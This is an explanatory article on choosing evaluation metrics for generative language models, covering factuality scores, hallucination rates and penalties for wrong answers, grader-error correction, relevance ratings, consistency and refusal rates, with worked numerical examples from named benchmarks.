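# Choosing metrics for generative model evaluation: factuality, relevance ratings, run-to-run consistency and refusal rate

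## The four metrics and what makes a measurement valid

A generative language model is a program that produces text in response to text. To evaluate one, a tester gives it a set of prompts, scores the responses and summarizes the scores in a few numbers. Testers often report four such numbers together: how many of the model's statements are true, how relevant its answers are on a graded scale, how much the results change when the tester repeats the test, and what share of harmful prompts the model refuses. Each measures much less than overall quality and safety, though readers tend to treat the four together as a verdict on both.

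Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean the bathroom?" and it replies, "No. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which is toxic." The reply is true, and it is fully relevant because it addresses exactly what the user asked. One response can't show whether the assistant would give the same answer again, so the tester has to ask several more times. The assistant was right not to refuse. The reply mentions a toxic gas, but the user only wants a clean bathroom, and a refusal would leave them worse off.

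Each of these questions has a metric to go with it:

- Factual accuracy is the share of a model's answers, or of the single claims inside longer answers, that are true.
- A relevance rating is a grade on an ordered scale, commonly from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (fully relevant), for how well a response addresses the prompt.
- Run-to-run consistency is the degree to which the same prompt, or the same whole test, gives the same result on repetition under the same settings.
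- The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines to answer. The bleach question is legitimate, so a refusal there would be an over-refusal, which testers count separately.

The four metrics are logically independent, so no score on one determines the score on another. Some invented replies to the bleach question, with invented scores, illustrate this.

| Reply | True? | Relevance (1 to 5) | Same answer in ten runs | Refusal? |
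|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No. The mixture gives off chlorine gas." | Yes | 5 | 9 of 10 | No |
| "People have made vinegar for thousands of years." | Yes | 1 | 4 of 10 | No |
| "Yes, and it makes a stronger cleaner." | No | 5 | 10 of 10 | No |
| "I can't help with that." | Nothing to check | 1 | 10 of 10 | Yes |

A model that replied "I can't help with that" to every prompt would be perfectly consistent and would never state a falsehood, but it would have a refusal rate of 100% and be useless.

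This independence depends on definitions that keep the four metrics separate, and in practice they sometimes don't. Microsoft's documentation page *Evaluation and monitoring metrics for generative AI* gives two relevance scales. One rates an answer from one to five stars by how well it addresses the main aspects of the query. The other is for testers who can supply a correct reference answer, and a reply that contradicts the reference gets a 1 or a 2, however directly it addresses the question. The "stronger cleaner" reply would fall from a 5 to at most a 2 on the second scale, because that relevance rating partly measures factuality.

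### Why the same prompt gets different responses

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text.

Suppose that after the bleach question the model assigns "No" a probability of 0.90 as the first token and "Yes" a probability of 0.06. A single run will most likely open with "No", but the chance that ten runs all do is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The first token matters a lot because every later probability depends on the text so far.

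A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token. Some variation remains even at zero, for example from the way a provider batches requests, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The machine-learning writer Raschka says the system prompt, length limit and random seed can also change a response, and recommends that testers record all of these settings, including temperature.

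### Three kinds of grader

A grader turns each response into a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, sorts graders into code, people and other models.

The simplest grading code is a keyword rule. A page of Anthropic documentation gives two tests, which check whether the output equals the expected answer or contains a key phrase. A rule might count a refusal whenever "can't help" occurs. This is fast, cheap to run and gives the same result every time, but it would also count "I can't help stressing this, never mix them" as a refusal. Exact matching can instead reject good answers. As Raschka points out, "Madison" and "The capital is Madison" are different strings, though both may answer the same question correctly.

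Human raters can handle paraphrase and nuance, and testers commonly use their judgments as the standard for checking the other graders. But human raters are slow and expensive. They also disagree with one another, overlook errors outside their own field and favour familiar writing styles, so their scores still contain error. Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* says that evaluation is subjective for human raters too.

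A model judge is a language model that receives the prompt, the response and scoring instructions, and returns a score. It can score far more free text than people can. But because its output is sampled, the score may change from run to run. It is also biased in some ways, such as giving higher scores to longer answers.

### From a concept to a number

Testers usually measure refusal rate to learn about safety or quality, neither of which has a unit. Social scientists have faced this problem for decades with concepts like democracy and ideology, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow their four-level procedure. The background concept is the loose set of meanings that people attach to a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, chosen from those meanings and tied to something observable. The measurement instrument is whatever applies the definition,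 such as annotation guidelines, a grader or a rule for adding up scores. The measurement is the resulting number.

To measure safety, a tester might start with the background concept that an assistant should neither cause harm nor help others cause it. The tester then defines safety as declining requests that break a written usage policy. The instrument is a keyword rule for detecting refusals, which the tester applies to the responses to 500 policy-breaking prompts. The rule classifies 470 responses as refusals, so the measurement is 94%.

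Any of these steps can fail. The definition may leave out something that matters. The most dangerous reply in the table above recommends the mixture, but a refusal rate on policy-breaking prompts excludes it because the user's question was harmless. A definition can also be precise but worthless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example in which a tester defines undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". It also notes that most studies of attempts to get around a model's safeguards equate safety with refusal, and that researchers increasingly question this.

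The instrument may also fail to match the definition, because the grader miscounts or some of the "harmful" prompts aren't harmful. And a tester can apply a sound instrument to too few prompts, or to prompts unlike those real users send.

The refusal rate in this example is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for safety. Nobody can measure safety directly, so testers have to use a proxy, and what matters is how good it is. According to the International Network's guidance, testers can end up with a poor proxy when they decide to automate grading, because this pushes them towards whatever a machine can score easily, which may not be what they set out to learn.

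Published tests don't always define clearly what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets with a scoring rule) from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes that testers write the definition as a structured specification before they build anything, partly so that it can inform the instructions for a model judge.

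### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its makers say it captures. Reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions.

The keyword rule can be perfectly reliable without being valid. It returns the same count if a tester runs it twice on the same 500 responses, but both counts are wrong if it mistakes emphatic warnings for refusals. Adding more prompts would narrow the error bars without correcting this mistake.

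Run-to-run consistency is a property of the model under test, while reliability is a property of the measurement. The two are related, because a test that takes one response per prompt will give an unstable score if the model's responses vary a lot. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which help readers tell a real difference between models from luck.

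When there is no true safety score to compare against, one way to check validity is to test whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models in a similar order and benchmarks for different concepts agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among benchmarks that purport to measure refusal, the correlations between model rankings varied widely and were often near zero or negative. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or model judge) was about twice as strong a predictor of similar rankings as a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests that use a model judge.

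Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Refusal may have several parts, and two tests can each measure a different part properly. Still, a refusal score gives very little information unless the test and the grader are named.

### What grader error does to a rate

Grader error is the one failure here that a tester can calculate and partly undo. Take a yes-or-no score, such as whether a response is harmful. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of harmful responses that the grader flags as harmful, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Then, on average:

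observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the real cases the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. The formula also works with "correct" or "refused" in place of "harmful".

Chouldechova and colleagues compare two equally unsafe systems. Each gives a harmful response to half of the prompts, a true rate of 0.5. The grader judges about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it makes different mistakes on each. On system A, the grader has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16. Out of 1,000 responses, it flags 380 of the 500 harmful ones and 80 of the 500 harmless ones, for an observed rate of 0.46. On system B, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.30, so it flags 450 and 150, for an observed rate of 0.60. System B looks 14 percentage points worse entirely because of the grader's errors, and the 80% accuracy figure would not reveal this.

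Real graders can make more errors on one model than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of responding safely that a rule-based grader and a model judge both often marked as harmful, though they rarely made this error on other models.

The direction of the error depends on the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of a grader with the same error rates as system B's. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 0.75 and too low when it is above. A system that never responds harmfully would still score 0.30. The grader also understates differences between systems. Because TPR minus FPR is 0.60, a true gap of ten points shows up as six.

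### Correcting an observed rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system B, which removes the false difference between them.

The correction requires TPR and FPR, which a tester estimates from a calibration set of responses that both people and the grader have scored. The set needs enough harmful and harmless responses to estimate each rate. The human labels count as the truth, so the method can't repair careless labelling or a bad definition. In one case that Lee and colleagues plot, with a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.3, an observed rate of 0.3 and unlimited test responses, a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 calibration examples.

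The grader must also beat chance, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes as TPR greater than FPR. A grader that barely beats chance isn't much use, because the correction divides by the difference between the two rates. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.7 points in the corrected rate when that difference is 0.60, and ten points when it is 0.10.

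Finally, the error rates have to apply to the system under test. Reusing one calibration set for several models saves a lot of human labelling, and is valid if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether a response is truly harmful (or correct), whichever model wrote it. Otherwise, the correction can make the estimate less accurate. For example, using system A's error rates for system B gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.73, which is further from the true 0.50 than the uncorrected figure was.

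Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 points, but the raw scores from two model judges put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Correcting the scores with shared error rates put it even further behind, by 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left intervals about 1 wide on a scale from −1 to 1. These problems arose because the judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with TPR minus FPR of 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other.

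Fiedler recommends checking whether TPR minus FPR is similar across models before sharing a calibration set, and treats a pass as necessary but not sufficient. Systems A and B pass because TPR minus FPR is 0.60 for both, but borrowed error rates still make the estimate for system B wrong by 23 points. A tester therefore has to check TPR and FPR separately for each model. If the grader is weak, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the estimator with the most favourable result.

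## Factual accuracy on short questions

Factual accuracy is easiest to grade on questions with one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 questions of this kind. One asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Models normally answer closed-book, meaning without documents or a search engine. A model judge compares each response with a reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last grade is for abstentions, such as "I don't know."

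Some tests add a fourth grade, "partially correct". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton and to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough.

### Four scores from the same grades

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and N the number of questions. Testers combine these counts in several ways:

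- Accuracy is c / N, the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- Accuracy among attempted answers is c / (c + i), which leaves abstentions out.
- The hallucination rate is i / (N − c). Of the questions the model didn't get right, this is the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining (or giving a partial answer).
- The net score is 100 × (c − i) / N. It runs from −100 to 100, and an abstention counts as zero.

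Take three invented models, each with 100 questions to answer. Model A always answers, B abstains on 40 questions, and C abstains on 90.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 | 2 |
| Incorrect | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | 2% |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | 60% | 83% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 20% | 8% |
| Net score | 20 | 40 | −6 |

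A has the best accuracy, B the best net score and C the best hallucination rate. Most people would not want to use C, which answers ten questions and gets eight of them wrong. Its hallucination rate is low because the denominator includes its 90 abstentions. A's rate is 100% because it never abstains, and a model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would have the same rate. The hallucination rate therefore measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer, but not how often it lacks one.

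Accuracy among attempted answers has a similar weakness. A model could score 100% by answering one question correctly and abstaining on the other 99.

### The same split in current results

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis now runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an updated version of the test by Jackson and colleagues, with 3,000 questions and no tools. On its leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Other models have the three lowest hallucination rates, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at 4% each and LFM3-1.7B at 8%.

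Fable's published accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of questions incorrectly. Since it failed to answer 21% of questions correctly, its derived hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. On this metric Fable, the most knowledgeable model on the list, looks far worse than LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and fits in about a gigabyte of memory.

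LFM3-1.7B answers few of the benchmark's public questions correctly. In *Introducing LFM3* (2026), its developer, Liquid AI, reports an accuracy of 7.07%, a hallucination rate that is coincidentally also 7.07%, and a net score of 0.50. These figures imply that about 6.6% of its responses were wrong and about 86% were abstentions or partial answers. Of the responses that were either right or wrong, only about 52% were right. The model resembles the invented model C but performs much better.

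Its tendency to decline questions is still useful. In the same comparison, Qwen3.5 4B, which has more than twice as many parameters, got 15.67% of the questions right but gave wrong answers to 86% of the rest, for a net score of −57.17. Someone who had to rely on one of the two without checking its answers would do better with the smaller model, even though it gets fewer questions right.

Two models can also get similar net scores with very different accuracy and hallucination rates. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% on the previous version of the benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 63% and 51%. Their net scores were 42 and 43. These rates imply that Astra gave about 13 more right answers per hundred questions and about 11 more wrong ones, differences that nearly cancel out in the net score. Argon's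 15% here can't be compared with its 4% on v1.1 because the question sets differ.

Artificial Analysis no longer uses the net score in its overall Intelligence Index, which instead gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Oddly, a model like Fable can score slightly lower under this weighting by answering one more question correctly. Suppose it has 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions, and then turns one abstention into a right answer. Its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 12/21 to 12/20, so the two components together fall from 10.04 points to 10.00.

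### Why accuracy rewards guessing

None of this would matter much if the choice of metric only affected who came first in a table. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper in *Nature*, argue that it also affects how models behave. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention.
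2. A model that is unsure can still name some answer with a chance above zero of being right.
3. So a guess always has a higher expected score than an abstention, however unsure the model is.
4. Most of the benchmarks that people pay attention to are scored this way.
5. Developers use those benchmarks to choose training data, training methods and finished models.
6. Development therefore tends to produce models that guess.

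The third step follows from the first two, and the paper proves it formally. For the fourth, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten evaluations from popular leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination, because abstaining doesn't help the user.

The argument depends most on its fifth step, which has the least evidence behind it. Developers plausibly chase headline scores, and three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they first published the argument, but the paper doesn't measure how strongly the scores shape training. Developers can clearly resist the incentive, since OpenAI itself released a model that often abstains and scores lower on accuracy as a result.

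That model is GPT-5-mini, which Kalai and colleagues compared with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA. The first three rows below are their results, and the last three are derived from them.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Incorrect | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Not attempted | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | 21% | 43% |
| Hallucination rate | 97% | 25% |
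| Net score | −56.2 | −4.8 |

A leaderboard that ranked these two by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The researchers then repeated the test, adding an instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower in the first test only because it guessed less often.

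The same numbers also give a rough idea of how sensible the abstentions were. GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per hundred under the new instruction, and gained about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones. That suggests it would have been right on only about 9% of the questions it had been leaving alone. (This is a derived estimate, and a loose one, because the answers to the other questions could also have changed between runs.)

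### Putting a price on errors

The traditional remedy, familiar from school exams, is to take points off for wrong answers. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the penalty. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − L(1 − p)

if it answers, and zero if it abstains. The two are equal when p(1 + L) = L, so the break-even confidence is

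t = L / (1 + L)

With no penalty (L = 0), the threshold t is 0 and every guess is worthwhile. The threshold is 50% when L = 1 (the net score), 75% when L = 3, and 90% when L = 9.

An equivalent rule avoids negative marks by giving a correct answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. If t is 0.75, answering makes sense only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues find this version simpler to understand and used it in their main experiment.

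At L = 3, the three invented models score as follows:

- A gets 60 − 3 × 40 = −60.
- B gets 50 − 3 × 10 = 20.
- C gets 2 − 3 × 8 = −22.

B is still first, but C now ranks above A. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which is higher than both A and C. A model's score is positive only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above t. B's accuracy is 83%, so its score stays positive up to a penalty of 5.

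A higher penalty also breaks the tie between the two real models. Based on the rounded figures from the earlier version of AA-Omniscience, Argon would score about 27 at L = 3 and Astra about 6. These scores are hypothetical because neither model was answering under that rule, and both might have abstained more under it.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm a mistake could do. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, while an invented capacity limit for an elevator could do a lot. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and any positive penalty L would satisfy that ranking. Kalai and colleagues consider a penalty of 1 better than none but not right everywhere.

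Penalties for wrong answers also allow a program that never answers, and so scores zero, to outrank models that do. When Jackson and colleagues published their benchmark in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best had 4.8, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have come fourth. This is less of a problem now that the leading model scores 67, but it still applies to small models such as LFM3-1.7B, which scores 0.5.

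### Telling the model the rule

A penalty is an odd incentive if the model isn't told about it. Students guess more when they know that wrong answers aren't penalized, and Kalai and colleagues propose giving models the same information by writing the scoring rule into the prompt, which they call an open rubric. AA-Omniscience already does this in part. Its prompt includes instructions to answer only if confident and a statement that abstaining is better than being wrong, but no numerical scoring rule.

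To see what difference the rule makes, the researchers tested a simple method of reducing hallucinations on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They ran the models in February 2026 with default settings, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

In this method, the model answers the question twice, independently, then receives both answers and judges whether they are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. This treats agreement between samples as a sign of truth, which is only sometimes justified, but the researchers chose the method because it was simple, not because it was the best available.

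Each table cell gives two scores per 100 questions, first without the consistency check and then with it. In the "rule unstated" columns, the model saw only the question. In the other columns, the prompt also included that column's rule.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Net score, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
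| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, shown in the first column. But it also cut wrong answers, calculated as accuracy minus net score, from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that removed about two thirds of these models' errors.

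With the rule stated, the check improves every score, including accuracy. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check. However, the accuracy gains of one or two points come from a different method from the one that lowered accuracy in the first column. Abstaining made no sense when the stated rule had no penalty, so the researchers changed the last step and had the model pick the better of its two answers.

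The second column also shows that the check raises the net score even when the model isn't told about the penalty. The penalty itself is the main reason a developer's decision about using the check would reverse. Explaining the scoring in the prompt also changes the models' behaviour. Without any consistency check, it raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22.

The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, even though the prompt made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. At L = 9, fewer than 90% were right. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the models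 misjudged their chances or judged them correctly and answered anyway.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, gives a similar informal example. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

So a stated rule moves behaviour in the right direction but doesn't reliably enforce a threshold. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when there was no penalty, but that is the easier change because it doesn't require judging which answers are doubtful. Responding correctly to a penalty requires the model to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Testers can measure this ability by running the same questions at several penalties and reporting the accuracy among attempted answers at each, next to the threshold in the prompt.

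Testing without a stated scoring rule is still useful because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, real users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A model that abstains sensibly only when the prompt states the scoring rule may go back to guessing in ordinary use.

### Wrong reference answers and lopsided topics

All of these scores assume that the reference answers are right. Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and estimated that about 3% of its questions are flawed. If the reference answers to 3 questions in 100 are wrong, a model that knows every fact will have an accuracy of 97%. Its net score will be 94, because on each of those questions it loses a point it deserved and another as a penalty. Heavier penalties make a benchmark more sensitive to bluffing, but they also magnify the effect of wrong reference answers,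 so the same model scores 88 at L = 3 and only 70 at L = 9.

Ambiguous questions do similar damage. The program that writes questions for AA-Omniscience includes a step to revise them. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" had many possible answers, so the program changed it to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020. It discarded questions it couldn't fix, including one that asked for the date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

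Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google made SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, reduced the number of questions drawn from the same web sources, dealt with questions where sources disagreed about the answer, and rebalanced the topics. They also gave acceptable ranges for some numerical answers so that the grader wouldn't have to decide how close an answer had to be. At release, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, an F1 score of 55.6. Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

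F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones, or 2c / (N + c + i). The invented models A, B and C score 60, 62.5 and about 4. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator, so guessing raises the expected F1 whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score, which for B is 31%. F1 therefore rewards some guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right, which the net score doesn't.

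Rebalancing the topics matters because a single accuracy figure is an average that depends on the mix of questions in the test. Suppose one model gets 80% of science questions and 40% of sports questions right, and another gets 60% of both. They tie on a test split evenly between the two topics. The first model wins by 68 to 60 if 70% of the questions are about science, but loses by 52 to 60 if 70% are about sports. The best model also varies by topic in practice. Jackson and colleagues covered 42 topics in six domains, such as law and health, and found that the leading models in those domains came from three different laboratories.

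The obscurity of the facts may affect the score even more than their subject does. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a model that has only been pretrained will hallucinate on at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, for instance in an obituary, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make errors on capital cities, which appear many times. A test writer can therefore change the score substantially by choosing more or less obscure facts, even if every question is fair.

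AA-Omniscience's questions are meant to need an expert, and its makers tested them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. Version 1.1 then dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores without any change in the models. An accuracy of 79% on this benchmark therefore doesn't mean that a model gets a fifth of ordinary questions wrong.

### When the system can search

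Many deployed assistants can look things up, so a closed-book score describes only part of the system. Liquid AI tested LFM3-1.7B on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions across many subjects. Without tools, it scored 7.17% and Qwen3.5 4B scored 12.84%. With tools, it scored 13.90% and Qwen3.5 4B scored 11.60%, so anyone who had chosen between them on closed-book scores would have picked the one that did worse with tools. Liquid AI credits search for LFM3's improvement, but many of the questions test reasoning as well as knowledge, so the results don't isolate the effect of search on trivia questions.

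Jackson and colleagues argue that built-in knowledge still matters because a model has to understand the terms and acronyms in a question before it can search effectively, and because a model that already knows the answer can skip a slow and costly search. They support the first point with an example from a chat application, which makes it plausible but doesn't show how often this need arises.

Their case for the value of abstention seems stronger. A system that searches only when the model is unsure depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. With a model like A, which always answers, the system may not search on the questions that need it. If B passed the 40 questions it abstained on to a search engine, and search answered 30 correctly, the system would have 80 right answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates may suit this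 kind of work, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of only 16% in their tests but a hallucination rate of 26%, low for the time.

For a deployed system, the closed-book hallucination rate may be more informative than closed-book accuracy, as long as the tester also checks that the model isn't abstaining on nearly everything. Neither number can replace a test of the whole system with search on, because the model may search for the wrong thing or misread what it finds. That test needs some questions with no available answer, such as the birthday of a private person who has never published it. Search can't help with those, and accuracy alone would score a made-up date no lower than an abstention.

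## Factual accuracy in long answers

A one-line answer to a trivia question is right or wrong, but a paragraph usually makes many statements, and some can be true while others are false. Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Is honey a good cough remedy for the whole family?" and it replies:

> Honey is lovely stuff. Bees make it from nectar, and it consists mainly of fructose and glucose. It can soothe a cough in adults and in school-age children. It is also safe for babies from six months. It keeps for years in a sealed jar, and if it crystallizes, gentle warming makes it runny again. Rapeseed honey crystallizes faster than acacia honey. The ancient Egyptians kept bees, and they put honey on wounds.

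A long answer may be nearly all true but wrongly imply that honey is safe for babies under twelve months. Doctors advise against giving honey to babies that young because it can cause infant botulism, a rare and serious illness. Marking the whole answer correct would hide a dangerous mistake, while marking it incorrect would score it the same as an answer that got everything wrong. Testers therefore usually split a long answer into claims, meaning single checkable statements, and score those.

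### From a paragraph to a score

The standard procedure has six steps. Language models do most of the work, with a search engine or an encyclopedia supplying the evidence.

1. Split the response into claims. The last sentence about honey contains two.
2. Make each claim understandable alone. "They put honey on wounds" becomes "The ancient Egyptians put honey on wounds." Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, give the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein whose second half, once split off, begins with "He". Nobody can check that half until the name is back in it.
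3. Drop whatever nobody can check, such as "Honey is lovely stuff."
4. Retrieve evidence for each remaining claim.
5. Label each claim as supported or not supported by that evidence.
6. Aggregate the labels into a score.

For the honey answer, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Bees make honey from nectar. | Supported |
| Honey consists mainly of fructose and glucose. | Supported |
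| Honey can soothe a cough in adults. | Supported |
| Honey can soothe a cough in school-age children. | Supported |
| Honey is safe for babies from six months. | Not supported |
| Honey keeps for years in a sealed jar. | Supported |
| Gentle warming makes crystallized honey runny again. | Supported |
| Rapeseed honey crystallizes faster than acacia honey. | Not supported |
| The ancient Egyptians kept bees. | Supported |
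| The ancient Egyptians put honey on wounds. | Supported |

Eight of the ten claims have support, so the answer scores 80%. Of the two that failed, the claim about babies is false. The claim about rapeseed honey is true, but it failed because the search in this example found nothing on the subject. The procedure measures agreement with the evidence it retrieves, which is a proxy for truth.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

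Three tools from 2023 and 2024 established this approach, and later work still builds on them. The comparison below draws mainly on the account by Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*

| Step | FActScore (2023) | SAFE (2024) | VeriScore (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Into "atomic facts" with one piece of information each; works only for biographies | Into individual facts, on any topic | Into verifiable claims only, on any topic |
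| Make understandable alone | No separate step | A separate rewriting step for vague references | Part of the splitting step, which takes in neighbouring sentences |
| Drop | Nothing | Claims that are irrelevant to the prompt | Unverifiable statements, during splitting |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Web search, ten results per claim |
| Usual score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

These differences are enough to change the score of the honey answer. FActScore treats every statement as checkable, so "Honey is lovely stuff" would become an eleventh claim with no support, for a score of 8 out of 11, or 73%. A strict relevance check like SAFE's might keep only the three claims about who can take honey, two of which have support, for a score of 67%. VeriScore would keep all ten and give 80%. (This assumes the same evidence each time.)

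VeriScore leaves out SAFE's relevance check, arguing that it removes too many verifiable claims. The worry seems reasonable, but without the check, a true statement about ancient Egypt in an answer about coughs earns as much credit as a true statement about coughs.

### Precision and F1@K

Let T be the number of claims in a response and S the number with support. Claim precision is

P = S / T

A tester normally calculates P for each response and averages the results, so a response with two claims counts as much as one with forty.

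Precision takes no account of how much a response says. F1@K adds a second quantity, recall at K, where K is the number of supported claims that counts as enough:

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 10, the honey answer has P = 0.8 and R = 0.8, so its F1@10 is 0.80. With K = 20, R falls to 0.4 and the score falls to 0.53. The answer itself doesn't determine the right K. Testers often use the median number of claims in the responses they are comparing, so adding another model to the comparison can change every model's score.

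Despite its name, this recall isn't the share of important facts that the response includes. It counts supported claims of any kind.

### Saying less and adding trivial truths

The easiest way to get high precision is to say very little. The reply "Bees make honey from nectar" has a precision of 100% but doesn't help someone with a cough. F1@K penalizes replies that say too little, so this one has an F1@10 of only 0.18.

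Amatya and colleagues tested FAITH, a training method intended to make models more factual. Their FAITH model had learned from short quiz answers, and when they asked it for biographies, its answers were typically about three words long. It had the highest precision of the six models they compared, 37%, but by far the lowest F1@K, about 0.04.

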